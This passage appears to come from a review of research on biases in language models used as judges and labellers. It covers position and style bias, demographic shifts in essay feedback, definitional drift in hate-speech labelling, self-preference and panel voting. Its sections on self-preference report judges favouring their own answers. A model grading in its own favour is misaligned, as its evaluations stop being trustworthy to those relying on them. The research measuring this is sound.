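The second precaution is to test the cue on the better answer as well as the worse one. If a judge is biased against padding, padding the worse answer only reinforces a correct verdict, so the judge appears unbiased. The bias shows up when the better answer is padded. Most earlier tests put the cue on the worse answer, so Lukassen and colleagues also added padding and citations to the better one.

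### The order of the answers

Position bias is much smaller in recent models. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of the answers changed a judge's verdict, beyond the changes expected by chance. The rate was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, both from 2024, and at most 6% for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was up to 24% for a typed decision model, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. All eight models had a position bias, although their instructions told them to ignore the order.

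The size of the bias still depends on the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models compare the MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts over repeated runs are no evidence that a judge ignores order.

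Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. On news summaries from SummEval, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which the model's verdicts conflicted between the two orders. The model chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever was shown first both times in one. In simulated legal disputes, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found significant position bias in eight judges after reversing the order of the parties and their arguments.

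The standard remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and combine the results. Each answer then appears once in each position, so a constant preference for one position cancels out, but this takes twice as many judgments. A verdict that changes with the order is also a warning that it may be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right on only 60% to 69% of pairs, and those that changed were right on 47% to 51%, about the rate expected by chance.

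### Contradictions across a set of answers

A judge's verdicts can contradict each other even when it compares each pair of answers in both orders. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no way to rank the three. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama 3.1 70B compare answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Contradictions remained in 15.2% of the groups of answers. Most involved ties, for example when A tied with B and B with C, but A beat C. That pattern need not be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Adding up the model's probabilities for each outcome over both orders, instead of counting conflicts as ties, reduced the contradictions to 4.4%.

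In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easier set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the harder set. The table shows how often the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, and how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

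| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easier set | Harder set | Verdicts to change, easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave conflicting judgments in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions, and different students judged the two orders. The figures therefore include disagreement between people, so they are a poor standard for a single judge. Conflicts on the harder set may also matter less, because some of those answers were probably about equally good.

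Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. They had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced conflicting pairs by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would need to change by 11.0%. Both are relative reductions, so a judge with conflicts on 40% of pairs would still have them on about 34%. A fixed rubric helps, but most of the inconsistency has another cause. Comparing the fixed rubric with a new one written for each pair would show whether the gain comes from keeping the criteria fixed or from spelling them out.

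More consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the rate of conflicting pairs had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2 and 0.80 with the error rate on misleading pairs from LLMBar. However, measuring consistency cannot reveal every bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

### Twelve biases in one benchmark

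JudgeBiasBench covers both order and style. To build it, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (March 2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had compared and prepared up to 500 pairs for each of 12 biases. For the seven style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature being tested to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The changes for the other five left the answers' wording intact, except that the gender and race tests added a sentence about the writer.

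The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after each change.

| Bias | Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 3 8B | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Worse answer is wordier | 66.0% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Authority | Worse answer cites sources | 28.2% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Beauty | Worse answer has attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.4% | 13.7% | 22.1% |
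| Assertiveness | Worse answer sounds certain | 35.3% | 17.7% | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Sycophancy | Worse answer flatters or agrees with the user | 39.7% | 26.9% | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| Sentiment | Worse answer has an emotional tone | 22.3% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Concreteness | Worse answer has more figures and technical terms | 45.5% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Bandwagon | Prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 43.6% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
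| Superficial reflection | A phrase such as "wait, let me think" precedes the worse answer | 13.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| Position | Worse answer moves to first place | 52.8% | 45.8% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Gender | Better answer opens with the writer's gender | 16.3% | 21.7% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| Race | Better answer opens with the writer's race | 21.7% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% |
| **All** | | **35.2%** | **22.2%** | **12.3%** | **10.2%** |
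| **Accuracy on unaltered pairs** | | **69.1%** | **75.8%** | **83.8%** | **83.9%** |

Stronger judges resisted most changes better than weaker ones. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as easily swayed by formatting as the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, and nearly as easily swayed by a claim of majority support.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unaltered pairs does not guarantee resistance. Their clearest evidence comes from two reward models, which are judges trained to return a single score. Both were right on 83% of unaltered pairs, but when the pairs were altered, one lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 11.4%. Among the 11 judges that write out their verdicts, however, ranking by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking by resistance, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation arises because the resistance measure doesn't subtract chance.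 A judge that guessed would lose half its correct verdicts on any second reading, with or without a cue.

Counting only the losses also makes strong judges look worse than they are. Over all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Claude's gains may come from chance, side effects of the rewriting or a bias against the cue.

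Most of these judges are now old, and the October 2026 tests by Lukassen and colleagues show that one bias has partly replaced another in newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it and often rejected the better answer once it was padded. Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer also swayed them. Averaged over the tests, their accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

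Some of that fall may reflect sound judgement. Both answers to these questions were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Padding or an angry tone can make an answer less clear, and a judge has good reason to distrust an invented citation. The results for tone support this, since some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. In JudgeBiasBench, two doctoral students who had to ignore the added feature checked 100 rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. Their check therefore does not show whether the feature itself affected quality.

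### Warning the judge and asking for a review

Two remedies need no new training. The prompt can name the bias and warn the judge about it, or the judge can be asked to check its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested both in October 2026 on 500 items for each of seven biases. Each cell shows the result with an ordinary prompt, with a warning and with a review. The figures are accuracy on altered pairs, except for position, where they are how often the verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped.

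| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
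| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

A review improved 20 of the 21 results. A warning improved only 13 and lowered seven, including all three for formatting, although Yin and colleagues also describe its gains as consistent. Many of these differences are small, and one percentage point represents only five items.

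The warning worked best against authority bias, where wrong answers cited invented studies. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors of this kind. The warning, given before the model reached a verdict, corrected 62 of them, while the review, done afterwards, corrected only 28. In a typical failure, the model recognised during the review that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its first verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

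The size of that gain is doubtful because the citations always appeared on the wrong answer. A judge that responded to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would score 100%. Lukassen and colleagues found that this kind of reaction can do harm. With no warning beyond their standard instructions, a typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when an invented citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A fair test of the warning would also put genuine citations on correct answers.

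The effect of the review is similarly uncertain because Yin and colleagues measured accuracy only on altered pairs. Some of the errors the review corrected may have been ordinary mistakes of knowledge or reasoning that a second look would have caught anyway. Naming the bias helped in some cases, though. On the length test, Claude's accuracy was 98.6% when the prompt named length and 94.8% when it asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias".

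Training can also reduce these biases. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature. Before training, the model lost 26.9% of its correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench. It lost 10.8% after this training and 20.7% after the same training without such pairs.

### Changing who wrote the text

Experiments on authorship keep the text the same and change what the labeller is told about the writer. Lukassen and colleagues attributed the worse answer to a famous model and the better answer to a weak model. This biased three of the eight typed decision models but none of the five ordinary judges from 2026. Models can also favour their own writing when no author is named.

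A test that adds a note about an answer's author needs a neutral note for comparison. Lukassen and colleagues found that a note describing the author as, for example, female or a refugee changed no more of the typed decision models' verdicts than a note describing the author as a software engineer. The gender and race results in JudgeBiasBench lack such a comparison, so some verdicts may have changed because an out-of-place opening sentence was added, regardless of its content.

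Describing the writer to a model has the largest effects in feedback on school essays. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) had four models comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that resembles a face. The essay stayed the same, but the prompt added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

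The researchers then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in comments for one description of the student than for another. Comments to students described as learning English dealt more with spelling, verb tenses and vocabulary and less with evidence and argument. Students described as weak got corrections, while those described as strong got suggestions for developing their ideas. Comments to Black students contained more praise and more about personal experience and social change, while comments to White students contained more about claims and evidence. Words such as "love" and "empathy" appeared more often in comments to girls than in comments to boys.

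To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues took the 20 most distinctive words for each description and calculated their share of the feedback. The share of words distinctive of feedback to English learners rose from 4.9% without a description to 8.7% with it, and the share for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Describing a student as White also raised the share of the words distinctive of feedback to Black students, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Names that suggest a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

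The researchers chose the 20 words for being common in the same feedback they then measured, so some increase was certain. The content of the shifts is better evidence than their size. Some shifts may be appropriate, because the prompt asked for comments that would best address the student's needs, and a teacher might well give an English learner more help with grammar. That defence is much weaker for race and gender, which don't indicate what an essay lacks.

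The study measured feedback, not marks, so it does not show that any group would receive lower grades. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all now old. Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* that the study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8. She also describes a teacher who avoids the problem by giving her writing tool a rubric and a goal for the assignment, but not the student's background.

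### From altered texts to ordinary scores

If adding a cue to an answer changes the verdict, the cue can sway the judge. How much it distorts ordinary scores depends on how often the cue occurs and which answers contain it. Suppose an invented citation reverses 20% of the verdicts against an answer. If a chatbot invents citations in 2% of its answers, 0.4% of its deserved losses become wins. If it invents them in half its answers and its rivals never do, the figure is 10%. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, but it produces a large differential error only in the second.

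Experiments that alter answers and correlations on unaltered answers can give very different results for the same model. In JudgeBiasBench, wordier wrong answers reversed 41% of the correct verdicts of Qwen 3 8B, a small model. On unaltered MT-Bench answers, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length for any of 21 judges, including Qwen 3 8B (all below 0.011). The results may differ because ordinary pairs seldom match a lengthened wrong answer with a shortened right one. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a length bias, because verdicts alone cannot separate a preference for length from real differences in quality.

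Position bias is easier to assess because every pair has an order. Swapping two unaltered answers shows directly how much their order affects the scores in question. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21, in line with its poor result on the altered pairs.

The distortion also depends on how close the answers are. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. A bias that hardly affects a comparison between a strong and a weak chatbot may therefore decide one between two leading models. The exceptions were tone and citations on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

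To estimate style bias directly, researchers need gold labels for a sample of the ordinary answers. They can then check whether the judge scores answers with the stylistic feature higher than equally good answers without it.

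## Studies that trace labelling errors to training

Altering a text shows what sways a labeller, but not what causes the weakness. One plausible cause is training, which has two main stages for most language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and usually add preference training, which rewards the kinds of reply that people or other models rated higher.

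Pretraining and preference training could both affect labels. During pretraining, a model learns which words tend to occur together, so it may call a post hateful because the post contains a slur, even if the writer quotes the slur to condemn it. It also learns the usual meaning of words such as "toxic", which may differ from the codebook's definition. Preference training tends to reward polite, cautious and balanced replies. A model trained this way might avoid calling a post offensive, or it might flag too many posts as a precaution.

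These explanations are mostly inferred. Confirming one requires changing the training while keeping everything else the same. Only a few experiments, all on self-preference, come close to that. The other studies compare finished models that differ in many ways. They show that models err in different directions, but not that a particular kind of training causes the errors.

### Built-in definitions

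The insult "you are awful at this" may be toxic in an online game, but it is not hate speech, because it does not target a group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses this example to ask whether a model applies the definition in its instructions or one it has already learned. The underlying study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer ones have since replaced. The models labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content.

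The researchers measured a model's built-in definition in three steps:

1. They asked the model to explain the concept in its own words, for example what makes content toxic.
2. Six programs turned this explanation and the dataset's official definition into lists of numbers, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings.
3. The average closeness over the six programs was the model's score for that dataset.

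Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62) over 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the researchers added a sixth dataset for this test. They also tested whether the models had memorised the texts, by giving each model the first 40% of a text and measuring how well it reproduced the rest. Memorisation does not explain the result, because it had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy.

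A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about a sixth of the variation within datasets. It may also reflect general ability, since a more capable model could be better at both explaining concepts and labelling texts. The analysis controls for differences between datasets but not between models. A stricter test would check whether each model does relatively well on the datasets whose definitions are closest to its own.

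### How far written definitions move the labels

When the prompt gave only the task's name, the nine models labelled 80.3% of texts correctly on average. Adding the dataset's definition raised this to 82.0% but changed 11.3% of the labels. Because there were only two possible labels, about 6.5% of texts must have gone from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. Adding the definition therefore corrected about a third of the original errors but caused errors on 6% of the texts the models had first labelled correctly.

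Casanova and colleagues similarly report that 34.8% of errors were corrected on average over a range of prompts. Their error counts suggest that this average includes prompts with the wrong definition, but the calculation above gives nearly the same result for prompts with the right one. The share corrected ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. When a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong label, new prompts corrected only 21% of the errors. At 60% to 70% confidence, they corrected 52%, about the same as random guessing between two labels.

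Some of the errors that no prompt corrected may be mistakes in the gold labels. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias in labels for comments about particular groups, and every model still corrected fewer than half its errors. This makes that bias an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out other labelling problems.

The models also followed definitions that were wrong for the task. The researchers gave them definitions from other datasets, some narrow and some broad.

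| Borrowed definition | Share of texts flagged, compared with the gold labels | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 12.1 points too low | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 7.2 points too low | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Offensive tweets (medium) | 5.1 points too high | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Rude or disrespectful comments (broad) | 8.8 points too high | 81.1% | 85.0% |
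| Toxicity in gaming (broad) | 13.1 points too high | 76.4% | 88.5% |

Switching from the narrowest to the broadest definition changed the share of flagged texts by about 25 percentage points, so a built-in definition can be changed considerably. Stated confidence barely changed, so it can't be used to detect a wrong definition.

Casanova and colleagues also report slightly higher accuracy with the Fox News definition on other datasets (82.6%) than with the right definitions (82.0%). But the first average leaves out the Fox News comments, on which the models had the lowest average accuracy with borrowed definitions, so the right definitions may still be better on the same texts.

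All nine models had been trained further after pretraining, so the study does not show which stage produced their definitions. It also does not show whether a model was unable to apply a definition or had been deliberately trained to be cautious. Comparing each model with its pretrained version would help answer both questions.

### Leniency, overcorrection and neutrality

In survey research, social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for something similar in three small open models, Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language and the writer's position on abortion, among other things. The table gives the results with a neutral prompt, including true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR).

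| Model | Hate speech: TPR | Hate speech: FPR | Offensive language: TPR | Offensive language: FPR | Abortion tweets labelled "against" (gold: 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68.4% | 23.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 94.9% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 16.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen | 93.5% | 53.3% | 73.7% | 18.1% | 43.9% |

Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets and almost never flagged a harmless one, which Kotte calls leniency. On hate speech, Mistral and Qwen erred in the opposite direction and flagged more than half of the harmless tweets, which he calls overcorrection. They labelled 75.2% and 70.6% of all tweets as hate speech, compared with 43.0% in the gold labels. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hate speech, but only because it wrongly flagged as many harmless tweets as it missed hateful ones (13.6% of the sample each).

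Attributing both leniency and overcorrection to preference training does not predict which of the two a model will show. The direction of the errors also varied with the task. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of the harmless ones. A prompt that stressed safety and avoiding harm should make a cautious model flag more, but it slightly lowered the share of tweets labelled as hate speech in all three models. Kotte does not claim that training has been shown to be the cause, because the models differ in their pretraining data as well as their later training.

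All three models labelled far too few tweets about abortion as opposed and too many as "none", an error Kotte calls neutrality bias. It appeared with all four prompts he tried. The closest estimate of opposition, from Mistral when it reasoned before answering, was still 13.6 points too low.

Ordinary mistakes can produce part of this pattern. When one label is much more common than the others, most errors take texts away from it. Suppose a model mislabels 35% of the tweets in each category and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. The share labelled "against" then falls from 67.5% to about 50%, and "none" rises from 16% to 25%, even though the model has no preference for neutrality. Zephyr's 27.9% is harder to explain this way, because choosing among the three labels at random would give 33%. The evidence for a real bias is therefore strongest for Zephyr, but it comes from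 280 tweets on one topic, and larger models may behave differently.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Researchers have linked self-preference to training more directly than any other bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, all long since replaced, each summarised news articles. Given one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model, each model then had to pick the better summary and, separately, the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summary in 73.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

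Panickssery and colleagues also found that, for each pair of models, the rates at which the two models preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If both models applied the same standard, the total would be 100%. For example, if GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own in 45% of the same pairs, the total would be 115%, so the models would be disagreeing in their own favour. However, different stylistic preferences could produce the same excess if each model writes in the style it rates highest.

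To test the role of self-recognition in self-preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries from pairs, using 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. Other models did not rate the trained models' summaries higher than before, so better writing did not explain the increase. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

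This is an experiment on training, but it leaves another explanation open. A model that has learned to choose its own text when asked who wrote it may also choose its own text when asked which is better. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. In a further test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on their choices in the other set, or on Llama 2's choices in either set.

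Self-preference may not require a model to recognise its own writing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism, in which a judge gives higher marks to text that is predictable to it. A model's own writing is highly predictable to it, and so is similar writing by other models.

### When a model's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's would be right to choose its own every time. Early studies that counted such choices could include accurate judgments in their measure of bias.

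*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge favours its own answer and that answer is correct, from harmful self-preference, where the answer is wrong. Larger judges and judges that reasoned before giving a verdict showed less harmful self-preference.

That pattern can arise without favouritism. A judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will mark its own answer of 54 right and another model's 56 wrong, and it would do the same if the two answers were swapped. In that case, the apparent self-preference comes from the judge's limited capability, and a reference answer should help. To isolate favouritism, researchers need to compare how the judge grades its own wrong answer with how it grades the same wrong answer from another model.

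*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three outside models as the gold label for open-ended questions. It measures self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself, minus the share that the outside models award to it. Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, and Llama chose Qwen's in 50.0%. The outside models chose Qwen's in 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The gold labels are uncertain, since they matched human choices on only 74 of 100 pairs.

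Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. Against the same strong rival, the 0.5B version of Qwen 2.5 gave itself 41.7 points too many, and the 14B version 2.1 too many. But this measure doesn't separate self-preference from poor judgement. A weak model that deserves to win 8% of comparisons but picks winners at random will award itself 50%, which is 42 points too many, even if it has no preference for its own work. The decline with size may therefore show only that larger models are better judges.

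The same problem affects the comparison of training stages. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the version with later training. This suggests that self-preference can exist before preference training. But a pretrained model has not been trained to follow instructions, so much of its score may reflect guessing.

Results from evenly matched pairs are more informative, because guessing would give each model about the right number of wins. A 32B reasoning model from DeepSeek deserved to win 49.0% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B but picked itself as the winner in 53.8%. This 4.8-point gap, measured on 500 questions, is far smaller than the gaps for the weak models.

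### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid part of this problem by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions and then acted as judges. The measurement has four steps:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.
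2. Each judge compares its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers count how often it chooses its own answer both times.
3. The judge also compares equal answers by two other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge chooses it both times.
4. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

The researchers also tested whether each judge could recognise the better answer in clear-cut pairs, with scores at least 2.5 points apart. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

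| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Chose the target both times | Self-preference (points) | Right on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev 72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
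| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero, so self-preference is not a general rule. A score near zero does not guarantee fairness either. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1, but it almost never gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped, and it was right on only 51% of the clear-cut pairs.

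Tech Times headlined its report on the study with the claim that smarter models are not fairer judges of their own work. The data fit that claim but do not show that smarter models are less fair. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy on clear-cut pairs and self-preference is about 0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. Of the 13 models that were right on at least 80% of those pairs, six clearly favoured themselves and four clearly favoured others.

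As Yang and colleagues define it, the baseline they subtract cannot remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though they say it does. The target is as likely to be the long answer as the short one, so preferring long answers doesn't change how often the judge chooses the target. The baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge's verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. If LongCat writes long answers and prefers long answers from anyone, that preference still counts as self-preference. A better baseline would be how often other judges choose LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

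The paired answers are also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in 52% of cases. When three people grouped answers of similar quality, their groups matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had chosen difficult cases. If GPT-5 and Gemini underrate a model's answers, that model can correctly choose its own answer and still appear biased.

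Self-preference can be reduced by changing only the judge's prompt. The judge chooses the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five wins. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. The reduction for LongCat was 69.9%, so the average for the other three must have been less than 20%.

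### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model because the two are related. Developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. If the model that wrote the text, or a close relative, later judges the new model, it may reward habits the new model learned from that text. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times describes three forms: the judge wrote the training text, the judge descends from the model that wrote it or vice versa, or the two belong to the same family.

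Chen and colleagues' experiment on shared training data indirectly supports the mechanism. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The two models' self-preference was then 2.1 and 1.1 points. For the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately, the paper gives two conflicting pairs of values, but each pair adds up to about 13 points. After the shared training, each model, when judging, treated the other's answers more like its own.

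Style appears to be part of the connection. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same lively style, the self-preference of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some self-preference remained, so content may matter too. The rewriting may also have reduced self-preference by making the answers more equal in quality.

Leakage is hard to rule out because developers seldom publish where their training text came from. Choosing a judge from another company does not prevent leakage if the tested model learned from that judge's output. The same uncertainty affects the gold labels in studies of self-preference. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, none from OpenAI or Gemini's line, but some may have learned from text those companies' models wrote. GPT-5 and Gemini could then overrate such a model's answers when setting the gold labels. In many pairs labelled equal,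 that model's answer would actually be the worse one, and if the model judged those pairs fairly, it would seem biased against itself.

### What shared errors do to a panel

A panel of judges seems a natural way to dilute one model's bias, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes panels of diverse models. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Take three judges that are each right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

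0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If the judges make identical errors, the majority is right on 80% of items, and the second and third judges add nothing. A panel can also do worse than its members. Suppose the judges grade 100 items, and every mistake is shared by exactly two of the three. Each judge still makes 20 errors, but the 60 errors fall on 30 items, and the majority is wrong on all of them.

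| How the errors of three 80% judges overlap | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same item | 100% |
| Independent | 89.6% |
| Partly shared, always by all three at once (correlation 0.39) | about 86% |
| Identical | 80% |
| Always two on the same item (correlation 0.375) | 70% |

Kohli measured the correlation of 0.39 in the panel of nine models. The last row has nearly the same correlation but a much worse result. The average correlation between judges is therefore not enough to predict how well a panel will do, so users need to check the panel's majority against gold labels.

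If three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, they give a unanimous verdict on about 52% of items, and 1.5% of those verdicts are wrong. Judges that all make the same errors agree on every item, but 20% of their verdicts are wrong.

Combining models with independent errors does not remove a bias that most of them share. If Kotte's three models voted on which tweets were hate speech, and their errors were independent within the hateful and the harmless tweets, the majority would flag 96% of the hateful tweets and 44% of the harmless ones. That is 66% of all tweets, compared with 43% in the gold labels, because Mistral and Qwen would outvote Zephyr. On abortion, averaging the three models' estimates gives 38.6% opposed, far below the true 67.5%, because all three estimates are too low.

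Shared training data could explain why models from different developers make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same web text, and some learn from text written by the same few models. Difficult or ambiguous items could also cause the same mistakes in models that share no training data. Training several models on separate data and having them label the same items would help to tell the two explanations apart.

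## Re-analyses of published research that used AI labels

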